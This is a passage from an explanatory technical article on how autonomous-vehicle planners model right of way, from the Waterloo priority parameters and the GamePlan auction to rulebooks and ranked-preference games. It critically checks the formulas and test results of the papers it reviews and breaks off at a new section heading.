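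*Dynamic Decision-Making Framework for Autonomous Vehicles in Urban Environments with Strong Interactions* (Shu, 2024), a Waterloo doctoral thesis, gives an earlier account of these parameters. It uses them to help the ego vehicle predict what other road users will do and to make its own driving follow the rules. *Game Theory in Autonomous Driving* (Khajepour, Lu and Shu, 2026) covers the wider subject, from formulating the game to building test vehicles.

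### From traffic rules to a number

The planner first filters out road users who don't matter to the decision, because each extra player makes the game slower to solve. *Game-Theory in Practice* (2024) describes a related shuttle-bus planner that uses such a filter to concentrate on the road users with a higher risk of collision.

The planner then sorts those who remain by right of way, which is "absolute" when the duty is clear-cut, such as stopping at a red light, and "relative" when it depends on who else is there, such as giving way at a yield sign.

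| Right of way | Examples | Parameter γ |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute high | Pedestrians and cyclists on or near the road | 1 |
| Relative high | Cars on the main road where the side road has a yield sign; cars going straight on a green light | 0.05 to 0.25 |
| Neutral | The car closest to its stop line at an all-way stop | 0 |
| Relative low | Cars facing a yield sign; cars turning on a green light | −0.25 to −0.05 |
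| Absolute low | Cars facing a red light; all the other cars at an all-way stop | −1 |

At an uncontrolled intersection, each car gets a value relative to the others, based on its distance from the centre and its likely path. If two cars arrive together, the one on the right ranks higher, as Ontario's rules require.

These categories are close to traffic law but don't fully match it. At an all-way stop, the planner gives priority to the car nearest its line, whereas the usual rule gives it to the first to arrive. A driver who stopped early but a little way back from the line could lose their turn to someone who arrived later and stopped further forward.

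Cyclists on the road get the highest value, 1, even where they have to give way. This is a sensible precaution, but it means the parameter reflects caution as well as right of way. The planner would model a cyclist who is slowing for a yield sign as having full right of way.

A single number per road user also can't represent priority to the right when four cars arrive together. The rule would require A's number to be below B's, B's below C's, C's below D's and D's below A's, which is impossible.

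For relative right of way, the size of the number depends on distance. The planner divides each approach road into N<sub>s</sub> sections of equal length ℓ, with at most five sections. For a car at distance d from its stop line,

γ = ±(N<sub>s</sub> − ⌈d/ℓ⌉ + 1)/20,

with a plus sign for high right of way and a minus sign for low. The brackets mean rounding up, so ⌈d/ℓ⌉ is 1 in the nearest section and 2 in the next.

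The paper's worked examples, which use two sections per road, don't follow this formula.

| Car | Formula | Worked examples |
|---|---|---|
| High right of way, nearest section | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Low right of way, nearest section | −0.10 | −0.05 |
| Low right of way, second section | −0.05 | −0.10 |

Dividing the section number by 20 would give the values in the examples, but it reverses the effect of distance. The paper's text doesn't resolve the conflict, because it describes both the positive and the negative parameters as increasing when a car approaches the intersection. That matches the formula for cars with high right of way and the examples for cars with low right of way.

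The formula and the examples give opposite results for a car approaching a yield sign. Under the formula, the car's parameter falls from −0.05 to −0.10, so the planner treats it as more yielding as it gets closer. Under the examples, the parameter rises from −0.10 to −0.05, so the planner treats it as less yielding. An engineer reproducing the planner would have to guess which version the team used.

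### What the number does to the costs

Each road user's cost function is a weighted sum of four parts: safety, efficiency, comfort and obedience to traffic rules. The first two mostly depend on the state, meaning where everyone is and how fast they are going. Comfort depends on effort, meaning how hard a road user steers, brakes or accelerates. The priority parameter changes the balance between state costs and effort costs through a factor h:

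h = 1 − 10γ for γ from −0.25 to 0,

h = 1 − 1.3γ for γ from 0 to 0.25.

The planner divides the state costs by h and multiplies the effort costs by h, so the weight of state costs relative to effort costs changes by a factor of 1/h².

| γ | h | State costs multiplied by | Effort costs multiplied by | State relative to effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.25 | 3.5 | 0.29 | 3.5 | 0.08 |
| −0.10 | 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.25 |
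| −0.05 | 1.5 | 0.67 | 1.5 | 0.44 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.05 | 0.935 | 1.07 | 0.935 | 1.14 |
| 0.10 | 0.87 | 1.15 | 0.87 | 1.32 |
| 0.25 | 0.675 | 1.48 | 0.675 | 2.19 |

For a car with a duty to yield (γ = −0.10), state costs count a quarter as much relative to effort as they do for a neutral car, while for a car with the right to go (γ = 0.05), they count about 14% more. The duty to yield therefore changes the modelled driving far more than the right to go does.

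A high right of way is meant to make a car assertive by putting more weight on keeping its speed and less on avoiding acceleration and braking. A low right of way shifts the weights the other way, so the car tends not to accelerate.

The paper's equations for solving the game don't quite match this description. They multiply state and effort costs by the same factor instead of dividing one and multiplying the other. Multiplying a player's whole cost function by a constant doesn't change which plan minimizes it, so those equations, taken literally, would largely cancel the parameter's effect. This is probably a notation error, since the text clearly describes the two costs as moving in opposite directions.

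### A duty to yield that weakens braking

State costs include speed and safety, and the safety part penalises a road user for coming too close to others, leaving the road or exceeding the speed limit. Dividing all state costs by h therefore reduces the penalty on a car that must yield for coming too close to the car with right of way. Effort includes braking, so slowing down also becomes more costly for the car that must yield.

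Suppose a car is travelling at its desired speed when another is about to cross its path. Let x be the amount by which it slows, in metres per second. Slowing by 4 would leave a comfortable distance, so the safety cost is (4 − x)². The cost of losing speed is x², and so is the cost of effort. With the priority factor included, the car's total cost is

J = [(4 − x)² + x²]/h + hx²,

which is lowest at x = 4/(2 + h²).

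The car that is supposed to yield (γ = −0.10) slows least, by 0.67 metres per second. A neutral car slows by 1.33, and a car with the right of way (γ = 0.05) slows by 1.39.

The parameter works as intended if the car starts from a standstill. Suppose the car would reach its desired speed by speeding up by 4 metres per second, while safety favours staying still. The formula is the same, but x is now the amount by which the car speeds up. The car that should yield speeds up by only 0.67 metres per second instead of 1.33. A negative parameter makes a car change its speed less, which amounts to yielding only if the car is already slow.

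The Waterloo planner's real cost functions are more complicated and include heavy penalties for getting dangerously close, so a car on course for a collision would probably brake whatever its parameter. The weaker safety term matters more when there is still some room, which is when a driver normally gives way.

One remedy would be to raise only the penalty for being close to a road user who has priority. If the safety term in the example counted four times as much and everything else stayed the same, the car would slow by 2.67 metres per second, twice as much as a neutral one. Pruekprasert and colleagues did something similar by making lower-ranked cars keep a much greater distance than the top-ranked one.

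### Does the number change who goes first?

In the arrival-time game, the cars prefer to arrive at 4 and 5 seconds, but in equilibrium they arrive at 3.5 and 5.5. Suppose car 1 faces a yield sign and has γ = −0.10, while car 2 has γ = 0.05. Departing from a preferred time takes braking or accelerating, so we can treat it as effort, and we can treat the gap between the cars as part of the state. The weight on the gap then changes from 0.25 for both cars to 0.0625 for car 1 and 0.286 for car 2.

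In the new equilibrium, car 1 arrives at 3.90 seconds and car 2 at 5.44. Car 1 is less assertive, speeding up to arrive only a tenth of a second early instead of half a second. But it still goes first, and the gap shrinks from 2 seconds to about 1.5. Car 2 still arrives 0.44 seconds after its preferred time, even though it has the right of way.

Other values from the permitted range don't put car 2 ahead either. The equilibrium gap is 1/(1 − w<sub>1</sub> − w<sub>2</sub>), where w<sub>1</sub> and w<sub>2</sub> are the two weights. With a negative parameter for car 1 and a positive one for car 2, the weights always add up to less than 1, so car 1 stays ahead. This game is much simpler than a real encounter, but it illustrates that adjusting the strength of each driver's preferences doesn't necessarily reverse their order.

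The Waterloo planner can also influence the order through the solver's starting guess. The team sets each vehicle's guessed acceleration over the first five time steps equal to its priority parameter, mainly to save computing time by starting closer to the answer.

For relative right of way, this nudge is tiny. With steps of a tenth of a second, a parameter of −0.05 reduces the guessed speed by 0.025 metres per second, so the car would fall about 12 centimetres behind over five seconds. That could determine which of two almost equally likely orders is favoured, but probably not when one car is clearly ahead. A parameter of −1 reduces the guessed speed by half a metre per second.

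For a human driver, the priority parameter is only a guess about whether they will obey right of way, just as the legal penalty was in Go and Yield.

### A cost for missing the stop line

The formulas for h don't apply to absolute right of way. Putting a pedestrian's parameter of 1 into the second formula would give h = −0.3, which would make effort a reward. Cars that have to stop at a line get an additional cost instead. If d is the distance to the line and L is the length of the planned path along the centre of the lane, the cost is

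R = 0 if L ≥ d, and (d − L)² if L < d.

If the stop line is 20 metres ahead, a path that ends after 15 metres gets a penalty of 25. A path that ends at the line gets no penalty, and neither does one that runs through the stop sign. As printed, the formula therefore penalises stopping too early but not failing to stop.

Reversing the inequality wouldn't be enough to correct it, because the formula measures the path using the nearest points on a centre line that ends at the stop line. Once the car passes the stop line, its nearest point stays at the end of the centre line, so L never exceeds 20 metres however far the car drives.

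The planner can still make the car stop if another cost holds it back. The paper describes a large penalty for any path that leaves the drivable space, and for a car approaching a stop sign, that space could end at the line. One cost would then draw the car up to the line, and the boundary penalty would keep it from crossing. On this reading, the car stops in the right place, but the penalty enforces the law.

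Both costs are also terms in a weighted sum, so a large enough reduction in the other terms could outweigh them. Planners that rank traffic rules above other objectives are designed to prevent this.

### Three simulated scenes and one bus

The Waterloo team tested the planner in single simulated scenes at an uncontrolled intersection, a yield sign and a stop sign. Each computation took under 30 milliseconds, less than 30% of the 0.1-second time step, so computing time doesn't seem to be a problem.

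In the uncontrolled scene, the ego vehicle encountered a human-driven car and two pedestrians. The pedestrians had absolute priority, and the two cars had the same right of way. The scene therefore tests whether the ego vehicle yields to pedestrians, but not whether a difference in parameters determines which of two cars goes first.

The road test was a single run of about 12 seconds at a two-way stop, using the university's shuttle bus. *WATonoBus* (2023) reports that the bus had by then run every weekday for almost two years, but the paper is about how the bus handles rain, snow and fog, and provides no evidence about right of way.

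The team also compared the planner with an older one, which gave up its own right of way. The older planner did not take anyone else's turn, so the comparison can't show that priority parameters prevent a car from taking a turn that isn't its own.

The team gives no violation rate over many runs. Even if the planner broke no rules in the three simulated scenes and the road test, four encounters are too few to estimate well how often it breaks one. A planner that broke a rule in one encounter out of five would still have a 41% chance of getting through four without a violation. The tests do show that the method can produce lawful driving in a few situations and run fast enough for a real vehicle.

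### Giving the turn to the most aggressive driver

A planner can also derive a priority number from how people drive. *GamePlan* (Chandra and Manocha, 2021) gives the first turn to the most aggressive driver, the second to the next most aggressive, and so on. It assumes that road users don't use traffic signals or right-of-way rules and don't communicate. The resulting priority number has no connection with the law.

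GamePlan tracks each vehicle for five seconds and scores its driving style with an algorithm called CMetric. The algorithm represents traffic as a network, with vehicles as points and the distances between them as links. Changes in a vehicle's place in this network reveal behaviour such as speeding, overtaking and weaving.

The score then becomes a bid in an auction modelled on those that search engines use to sell advertising slots. The highest bidder goes first. A driver who gets across in t seconds receives a reward of 1/t, multiplied by how much they value going early. The auction subtracts from this reward an amount that rises with the bids of the drivers who go after them. This amount corresponds to the price in an advertising auction, but no money changes hands, and Chandra and Manocha interpret it as the risk of going early.

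Suppose two drivers want to cross, and the first to go will be across after 2 seconds and the second after 4. The aggressive driver has a score of 3 and the calm driver a score of 1. If both bid their scores, the aggressive driver goes first. The reward is 3 × 1/2 = 1.5 and the price is 1 × (1/2 − 1/4) = 0.25, which leaves 1.25. The calm driver goes second, pays nothing and gets 1 × 1/4 = 0.25.

If the calm driver bids 4 to go first, their reward rises to 0.5. But they now have to outbid the aggressive driver, so their price is 3 × 1/4 = 0.75 and they end up with −0.25. Pretending to be more aggressive leaves the driver worse off, and Chandra and Manocha use this result to answer the objection that their planner rewards aggressive driving and so will encourage more of it.

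The answer works only if driving aggressively is really risky for the driver. Risk takes the place of the bill that a search engine sends in an advertising auction, and that risk falls if the other cars reliably give way to anyone who drives aggressively. A driver who learned that automated cars behaved like this could speed up and weave for five seconds, get the first turn and face little danger.

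The auction also treats the measured driving style as the driver's true valuation, with no independent way to distinguish an impatient driver from a patient one pretending to be impatient.

In simulations of a four-way intersection with some aggressive drivers, GamePlan nevertheless had far fewer collisions than other ways of choosing the order. Chandra and Manocha report the following collision rates for two shares of aggressive drivers.

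| Who goes first | 20% aggressive | 50% aggressive |
|---|---|---|
| Most aggressive driver (GamePlan) | 0.33% | 0.79% |
| Highest cash bidder | 2.48% | 8.29% |
| First to arrive | 7.18% | 15.87% |
| Random order | 14.79% | 37.77% |

Of these, first come, first served is the closest to the law at an all-way stop, yet it caused about 20 times as many collisions as GamePlan. Some of this difference probably comes from the set-up. If impatient drivers refuse to wait their turn, an order that puts them first matches what they would do anyway, although real intersections have such drivers too.

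Chandra and Manocha also report that their planner has higher success rates than several earlier planners, including 99.2% with ten vehicles. These comparisons are less reliable because the earlier planners had no public code, so the researchers tried to match their settings instead. The results for one leader-follower planner also add up to more than 100%, with collisions in 20% of runs, deadlocks in another 20% and success in 80%.

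A small demonstration with human drivers shows how hard it can be to distinguish driving style from right of way. An aggressive driver in a white car was driving along a road while a conservative driver in a black car was leaving a driveway. GamePlan ranked the white car first, and the black car yielded. In a second run without GamePlan, a neutral driver in a silver car left the driveway instead. Both cars stopped, and the white car moved off after 8 seconds.

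In both runs, the white car was already on the road and the other was leaving a driveway. Drivers leaving a driveway normally have to give way to traffic on the road, so GamePlan's order was also lawful. If the aggressive driver had been in the driveway, GamePlan would have let that driver go first, even though the other driver had the right of way. The silver car was also a different car with a different driver, so two runs can't show that GamePlan saved the 8 seconds.

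A planner could use the right-of-way number to determine the ego vehicle's own duties and the driving-style number to help predict whether other drivers will respect theirs. If an aggressive driver approached a yield sign, the ego vehicle would expect them to go and would let them through. If the ego vehicle faced the sign, it would wait even if the other driver seemed calm enough to brake. Shu describes a framework with both parts. It classifies other drivers as aggressive, neutral or conservative from how they move, and it takes its priority parameters from the traffic rules.

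## Can traffic rules be ranked above the car's other aims?

A priority parameter changes how much each of a road user's aims counts. The planner still adds the aims up, so a large enough gain on other aims can outweigh a traffic rule. In Go and Yield, for example, car A has the right of way, and car B receives a penalty of 5 for taking A's turn. That penalty no longer deters B once a long wait has raised the loss from mutual waiting from 4 to 10. A penalty of 50 would only postpone the violation, because the loss from waiting eventually passes 50 too.

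The alternative is to rank the aims. With a lexicographic preference, a driver compares two plans on the most important aim and turns to the next aim only if they tie, just as words in a dictionary are ordered by their second letters only if their first letters match. A lower aim therefore affects the choice only between plans that do equally well on every higher aim.

### What ranking changes

Suppose B ranks avoiding a crash first, leaving A its turn second and saving time third. The three numbers in each cell are B's scores on these aims, and lower is better.

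| | B goes | B yields |
|---|---|---|
| **A goes** | 1, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 2 |
| **A yields** | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 4 |

If A goes, B yields because yielding has the better first number. If A yields, the first numbers tie, and B yields because yielding has the better second number. Replacing the 4 with 10 or 10,000 would change none of this. Since B always yields, A's best reply is to go, so the lawful outcome is the only equilibrium.

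This strict ranking causes a problem if A's driver waves B through. With a weighted penalty, B would eventually go, but with ranked aims it waits forever, because no delay can outweigh the rule. A rule that ranks first therefore needs more careful wording. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll, 2020) uses the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, where giving way means not forcing other drivers to change speed or direction abruptly. If B's second score follows this definition, driving past A when A has stopped voluntarily scores 0, so B can go.

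Ranking can also reverse the order in which cars pass in the arrival-time game, which priority parameters could not do. Suppose each car minimises the squared deviation from its preferred arrival time, 4 seconds for car 1 and 5 for car 2. Car 1 faces a yield sign, so it also aims to arrive at least 2 seconds after car 2. If this rule ranks first, car 1 picks the time closest to 4 seconds among those that satisfy the rule. Car 2 then arrives at its preferred time of 5 seconds, and car 1 arrives at 7.

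If the rule instead penalizes car 1 by w for each second it falls short, car 1 arrives at 4 + w/2 seconds, up to a limit of 7.

| Weight w | Car 1 arrives | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 s | Half a second ahead of car 2 |
| 2 | 5 s | At the same moment as car 2 |
| 4 | 6 s | One second behind |
| 6 or more | 7 s | Two seconds behind, as the rule requires |

A separate collision penalty would prevent the cars from arriving together, but it wouldn't determine which goes first. The weight needed to make car 1 wait also depends on its preferred arrival time. If that were 2 seconds, the weight needed would be 10. With the rule ranked first, car 1 arrives at 7 seconds in either case.

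### Rulebooks

*Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes how engineers at nuTonomy, a self-driving car company owned by Aptiv, specified what their cars should do. They used a rulebook, which is a set of rules with an order of priority. Each rule is a function that scores how badly each possible outcome violates it, with zero meaning full compliance. An outcome includes the movements of everyone in the scene.

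The scores measure how badly a car breaks a rule, because sometimes it has to break one. A yes-or-no score for a speed limit would give a car that is already speeding no reason to slow down, so Censi and colleagues suggest counting the time spent above the limit. For collisions with people, they suggest measuring the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies.

Plans that fully comply with a rule all score zero on it, which also allows lower-ranked aims such as comfort or speed to decide between them. Minimising the risk of collision rarely produces such ties, so if that aim ranked first, it would decide almost everything, and the car might never move.

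In one of Censi and colleagues' examples, an obstacle appears too close for the car to stop, and the car can avoid it only by crossing a double line. The car crosses the line because the rule against collisions outranks the rule against crossing it.

In a harder case, the team gave the planner false input showing two oncoming vehicles, one in each lane, that had suddenly appeared about 12 metres ahead and were each approaching at 1 metre per second. The car was travelling at 9.5 metres per second and could brake at no more than 3.5 metres per second squared, so it was certain to hit one of them. With a single rule that scored the speed at impact, the planner swerved into the opposite lane, where it had more room to brake. When collisions for which the car would be at fault ranked above other collisions, it stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle on the wrong side of the road at a higher speed.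 Censi and colleagues think that priorities concerning safety and liability should be set by regulation after public debate, not by engineers.

A rulebook doesn't have to rank every pair of rules. One plan counts as at least as good as another if, for every rule it breaks more badly, there is a higher-ranking rule that it breaks less badly. Suppose a car has to pass a parked vehicle, and the rulebook has one rule about staying in lane and another about leaving enough clearance. If neither rule outranks the other, the rulebook doesn't determine whether the car should squeeze past or cross the lane boundary. In the team's tests, the car squeezed past when lane-keeping ranked first and crossed the boundary when clearance ranked first.

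An engineer can fill such gaps by adding a priority between two rules, merging two rules of equal rank into one score, or adding a new rule below all the others. Censi and colleagues prove that none of these steps reverses a preference the rulebook already contained. A country could therefore fix the most important priorities and leave the rest to manufacturers.

NuTonomy's production code had about 15 rules. Censi and colleagues estimated that covering all the traffic rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, sorted into roughly a dozen priority groups. The 200 would include rules for rare cases, such as not scaring farm animals.

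### Games in which every driver has a ranking

A rulebook ranks outcomes, but the ego vehicle controls only its own actions, and the outcome also depends on what other drivers do. To predict their actions, a game-theoretic planner can assign every driver a ranking of outcomes and look for an equilibrium.

In the urban driving games of Zanardi and colleagues (2021), avoiding collisions ranks above each driver's personal costs. Lercher, Mahesh and colleagues (2026) explain in *Auditable and Deployable Multi-Agent Motion Planning via Posetal Games from Legal Guidelines* that all drivers in these games share the collision objective, and that a driver's personal costs can depend only on that driver's own actions. Right of way fits neither level. It binds only one of the two drivers, so it isn't shared, and whether that driver has broken it depends on where the other one was, so it isn't purely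 personal either.

Zanardi and colleagues introduced a more flexible approach in 2022 called posetal games, named after partially ordered sets. Each driver can have any number of aims, and some can remain unranked relative to each other, as in a rulebook.

Lercher and colleagues derive the rankings for such games from law. A regulator sets a single ranking of general concerns, such as avoiding collisions and giving way, and the software determines how it applies to each participant in a particular encounter. They applied this to ships because the maritime collision regulations cover only pairs of vessels. With three vessels, the rules can conflict by requiring one to hold its course for a ship overtaking it and also turn to starboard for a ship crossing its path.

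Lercher and colleagues computed solutions for seven encounters between two to four vessels. Some solutions broke rules, but the team could certify that each violation was either unavoidable or forced by another legal requirement that the broken rule didn't outrank. They also proved that adding private aims ranked below the legal ones can remove equilibria but never create new ones, so a manufacturer's preference for saving fuel cannot create a new way to break the law. Four cars that arrive together at an uncontrolled intersection face a similar conflict between pairwise duties, but the team has not tested its method on cars.

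### The nested problem

Games of ordered preference, which Lee, Peters and Fridovich-Keil (2024) introduced in *You Can't Always Get What You Want*, require each driver to rank all aims, but let drivers choose from a continuous range of trajectories. With three aims, a driver's problem is

minimise J<sub>1</sub>(z<sub>1</sub>, z<sub>−</sub>) over z<sub>1</sub>,

where z<sub>1</sub> must minimise J<sub>2</sub>(z<sub>2</sub>, z<sub>−</sub>) over z<sub>2</sub>,

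where z<sub>2</sub> must minimise J<sub>3</sub>(z<sub>3</sub>, z<sub>−</sub>) over z<sub>3</sub>,

where z<sub>3</sub> must belong to Z(z<sub>−</sub>).

Here z<sub>−</sub> stands for the other drivers' trajectories, and Z(z<sub>−</sub>) is the set of trajectories that are physically possible and satisfy hard constraints such as staying on the road. J<sub>3</sub> is the cost for the most important aim. The problem is easiest to read from the bottom up. The driver first narrows Z(z<sub>−</sub>) to the trajectories with the lowest J<sub>3</sub>, then narrows those to the ones with the lowest J<sub>2</sub>, and finally chooses the one with the lowest J<sub>1</sub>. In equilibrium, every driver's trajectory solves that driver's nested problem, given the others' trajectories.

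Lee and colleagues solve all the problems together by first replacing the innermost one with the equations that any minimum must satisfy. These equations become constraints on the next problem out, and the solver repeats the step until one level remains. Some of the constraints require one of two quantities to be exactly zero, which ordinary solvers handle badly, so the method starts with a looser version of those constraints and tightens it step by step.

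In Lee and colleagues' main test, an ambulance approached two passenger cars from behind. The ambulance ranked reaching its goal above the speed limit, while the passenger cars ranked the speed limit first. All three had to avoid collisions. Lee and colleagues created 100 starting positions, and in most of them at least one vehicle had to compromise on its aims. Their method failed to converge in six cases, in which the vehicles were almost in a straight line.

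In the other 94 cases, they compared the ranked solution with a weighted sum that gave the three aims weights of 1, α and α². With α at 1 or 10, the ambulance ended an average of 0.17 or 0.18 units farther from its goal than in the ranked solution. With α at 30 or 50, the average gap shrank to between 0.04 and 0.05, but the results varied widely from case to case. Very large weights make the calculation numerically unstable, so raising α further is not a reliable way to imitate a ranking. The passenger cars behaved almost identically under both methods, and the weighted sum converged every time.

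In a second test, two cars met at an intersection, each with four ranked aims. One car's goal ranked above the speed limit, and it exceeded the limit of 10 metres per second. The other car, for which the limit ranked higher, obeyed it but fell short of its goal. A ranking therefore keeps a car within the law only if the engineer puts the law near the top. Right of way was not among the aims in either test, and the cars were equally responsible for avoiding a collision.

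### Making the calculation fast enough

Lee and colleagues' solution method is far too slow for a car. In *Approximate solutions to games of ordered preference*, de las Heras Molins, Roy-Almonacid and colleagues (2025) adapted it to a planner that keeps replanning and timed it on 20 variations of a scene with an ambulance and two cars. The method averaged 44.5 seconds with two levels of preference and 2,676 seconds, or about 45 minutes, with three.

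A method published in July 2025 uses iterated best response, with each driver optimising one aim at a time. After each aim, the solver records the best value and requires later steps to do at least as well on that aim. It takes its first guess about the other drivers from the previous plan. A single round took 0.36 seconds with two levels and 0.32 seconds with three.

That is still more than three times the usual limit of a tenth of a second. The method also doesn't guarantee an optimal solution, and in some cases the replies never converged, no matter how many rounds the team allowed. On average, though, a second round changed the trajectories very little.

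In March 2026, Lee, Li and colleagues published *Breaking Exponential Complexity in Games of Ordered Preference*, which attacks the problem at its source. In the original method, each level adds variables that the next level has to treat as decisions of its own, so the problem roughly doubles in size with every level. For a player with n decision variables, e equality constraints and q inequality constraints, K levels require

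2<sup>K−1</sup>(n + e + Kq) variables.

The new version leaves out the conditions on these inherited variables and needs only

(1 + K(K − 1)/2)n + Ke + K(K + 1)q/2.

The tests used abstract games with four players, each with ten decision variables, three equality constraints and two inequality constraints. The times below are for games with quadratic costs.

| Levels | Variables, old and new | Average time, old and new |
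|---|---|---|
| 2 | 136, 128 | 0.07 s, 0.05 s |
| 4 | 672, 408 | 2.32 s, 0.32 s |
| 6 | 3,200, 880 | Failed, 1.19 s |

With the dozen priority groups that Censi and colleagues had in mind, the formulas give 75,776 variables per player for the old version and 862 for the new one.

Omitting these conditions doesn't change the solutions when costs are quadratic and constraints are linear, under some technical assumptions. In other games, the new version keeps every true equilibrium but may add false ones. Lee, Li and colleagues give a test for recognising a true equilibrium, but acknowledge it is hard to carry out in general. In 100 random games with more complicated costs, the original and new versions gave closely matching solutions.

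### Turning a legal rule into a formula

Many traffic rules, such as waiting until another car has passed, concern the order of events. Engineers often write such rules in temporal logic, which adds a few symbols for time to the usual "and" (∧), "or" (∨), "not" (¬) and "if … then" (⇒). The most important are □, which means "at every moment from now on", and U, which means "until".

The duty of car B at a yield sign, when A is coming along the main road, could look like this:

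□( faces-yield-sign(B) ∧ approaching(A) ⇒ ( ¬enters(B) U has-passed(A) ) ).

In words, whenever B faces a yield sign and A is approaching, B stays out of the intersection until A has passed. But if A stops to let B through, A never passes and B can never lawfully go. We can fix this by replacing has-passed(A) with has-passed(A) ∨ gives-up-turn(A). Adding the exception to the "if" part would not be enough, because B's duty to wait begins before A stops.

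Esterle and colleagues split each German rule for dual carriageways into a premise and a conclusion, looked for exceptions elsewhere in the law, and broke the result down into labels that software can check. They left the formula for ordinary right of way to future work, but wrote out one priority rule, the zipper merge. When a lane ends, drivers in the continuing lane must let drivers from the ending lane in, one at a time.

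The formula involves three cars. Car i is in the continuing lane, j is directly ahead of it, and k is in the ending lane to their right. In slightly simplified notation, a zipper situation is

zip = left-of(i, k) ∧ ¬in-front-of(i, k) ∧ near(i, k) ∧ lane-ending(k),

and the rule is

□( zip ∧ follows(i, j) ∧ ¬merged(i) ∧ [ (follows(i, j) ∨ merged(j)) U merged(i) ] ⇒ □( merged(i) ∧ merged(j) ⇒ ¬follows(i, j) ) ).

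Here "merged" means that a car has passed the last point at which any car can merge. In the premise, car i has car k alongside or ahead in an ending lane, and i follows the same car j up to the merging point. In the conclusion, once i and j are both past that point, j must no longer be directly ahead of i, and k should be between them.

Every label then needs a number. Esterle and colleagues set "near" at 5 metres and "lane ending" at 20 metres of remaining lane in Chinese recordings and 55 in German ones, where the lane starts to narrow earlier. German law also requires a "substantially higher speed" for overtaking. Courts have set this difference at 10 kilometres per hour for trucks, and the team used the same figure for cars because they found no other. A planner that ranks the rule first will follow the chosen number exactly, so the engineer who picks it in effect decides part of what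 the law requires. The same formulas can also measure how well human drivers comply.

### Checking the formula while planning

A car could plan without regard to traffic rules, then check the plan and switch to a backup if it finds a violation. Esterle argues in the doctoral thesis *Formalizing and Modeling Traffic Rules Within Interactive Behavior Planning* (2021) that this works poorly for rules the main planner would often break, because the car would keep switching to the backup, which might be just to stop.

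Esterle's planner checks the rules while it searches for a plan, using Monte Carlo tree search, which explores a branching tree of possible moves by random sampling. Software first translates each formula into an automaton, a simple machine that moves between states as events occur. For the rule at the yield sign, the states might be "no duty", "must wait" and "violated". Each point in the tree stores the automaton's state along with the cars' positions. The planner can therefore check whether the next move would break a rule without replaying the earlier moves.

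The planner keeps separate scores for collisions, rule violations and comfort. It estimates these scores from random samples, so under strict ranking a single sampled collision could rule out an otherwise excellent branch. Esterle therefore sets a threshold for each aim. If two actions both meet it, the planner treats them as tied and compares them on the next aim. The thesis gives this example, in which scores closer to zero are better.

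| Action | Collision score | Rule score |
|---|---|---|
| Keep speed | −0.32 | −0.10 |
| Accelerate | −0.46 | −0.04 |
| Brake | −0.23 | −0.09 |
| Brake hard | −0.03 | −0.13 |
| Keep gap | −0.06 | −0.12 |

Under a strict ranking, the planner would brake hard, because that action has the best collision score. With a collision threshold of −0.19, braking hard and keeping the gap both count as safe enough. Neither meets the rule threshold of −0.02, so the planner keeps the gap, which has the better rule score. The thresholds thus let the planner give up a little collision score for a better rule score, which strict ranking forbids, but only between actions that already count as safe enough.

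Esterle tested the planner in simulated merges that started from recorded positions on a German road. Versions with neither the zipper rule nor the safe-distance rule broke the zipper rule in about 16 to 19% of runs. A version with only the safe-distance rule broke the zipper rule somewhat less often, because keeping a distance sometimes left room for the merging car. When the planner ranked both rules above comfort, it never broke the zipper rule and usually kept a safe distance. The order of the two rules made hardly any difference, so they rarely conflicted in these merges. The simulated drivers behaved as the planner predicted, which real drivers will do less reliably.

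### Conflicts, exceptions and emergencies

Legal rules can contradict each other. Esterle and colleagues point out that German law gives traffic on the main carriageway of a motorway the right of way, but also requires drivers to let others in at a zipper merge. The law does not state that the second rule is an exception to the first, so an engineer has to rank one above the other or let the planner choose.

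Ranking removes the need to write out many exceptions. Drivers sometimes break one rule to keep a more important one, and Esterle considers it hopeless to list every such situation in the formulas. A ranking covers them automatically. It doesn't cover exceptions that don't involve a conflict between rules, such as a driver giving up their turn, so those still have to be written into the formulas.

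Rules are harder to handle when compliance depends on other drivers. Suppose car i leaves a gap at a zipper merge but car k doesn't take it. Car j is then still directly ahead of car i after the merging point, so the formula counts a violation by car i, even though its driver did nothing wrong and could not bring about the required outcome alone. A rule that only required car i to offer a gap would be closer to the driver's duty. Censi and colleagues follow the same idea when they separate collisions by fault.

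Some frameworks handle emergencies by dividing rules into hard and soft ones. The three-level framework that Liu and colleagues proposed in 2022 lets a car break soft rules in an emergency. It must therefore define an emergency, or a car could treat any delay as one. A ranking needs no separate definition, because a car may break a rule only if keeping it would mean doing worse on something ranked higher, and arriving on time ranks below the rules.

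### Why ranking a rule first doesn't guarantee compliance

A planner that ranks a traffic rule above its other aims picks, from the plans it considers, the one it predicts will break the rule least. The car will obey the rule only if a lawful plan exists, the planner finds it and the predictions are right.

Sometimes no lawful plan exists. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, a passenger car ranks the speed limit above all its other aims but exceeds it to avoid a collision with an ambulance approaching fast from behind, because avoiding collisions is a hard constraint. Some of Esterle's simulated cars broke the following-distance rule because they started too close to the car ahead.

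A car can also get into such a position by not looking far enough ahead. *Predictive Traffic Rule Compliance using Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Mair and colleagues, 2025) describes a car overtaking a long truck as it nears a no-overtaking sign, where it must be in the right-hand lane. If the car plans only 2 seconds ahead, every plan looks lawful until the sign comes within range, and by then the truck is in the way. Ranking the rule higher would not help. The team instead trained a neural network to estimate future violations beyond the planning horizon, and the planner uses this estimate as its cost function. The car can then move over early, but its compliance depends on the estimate's accuracy.

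The planner may not find a lawful plan even when one exists. The solver may fail to converge, as it did in six of Lee and colleagues' 100 cases, or the faster version may converge to a false equilibrium.

Wrong predictions are especially dangerous when the planner models other drivers as also ranking the law first. Suppose the ego vehicle, car A, has the right of way over a human driver in car B. If A's model of that driver uses a weighted penalty for breaking the law, it predicts that B will go out of turn when the driver is in enough of a hurry. If the model ranks the law above time, it predicts that B will wait however long it takes, so A will always go. A strict ranking is therefore safer as a limit on the ego vehicle's own behaviour than as a prediction of other drivers' behaviour.

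## How do people give way, and do the models capture it?

A planner that predicts what other road users will do has to allow for them sometimes breaking the law. Some violations come from one driver's lapse or impatience. In other cases, people regularly settle on an order of passage that the traffic rules forbid, and game theory can help explain why.

### The zebra crossing game

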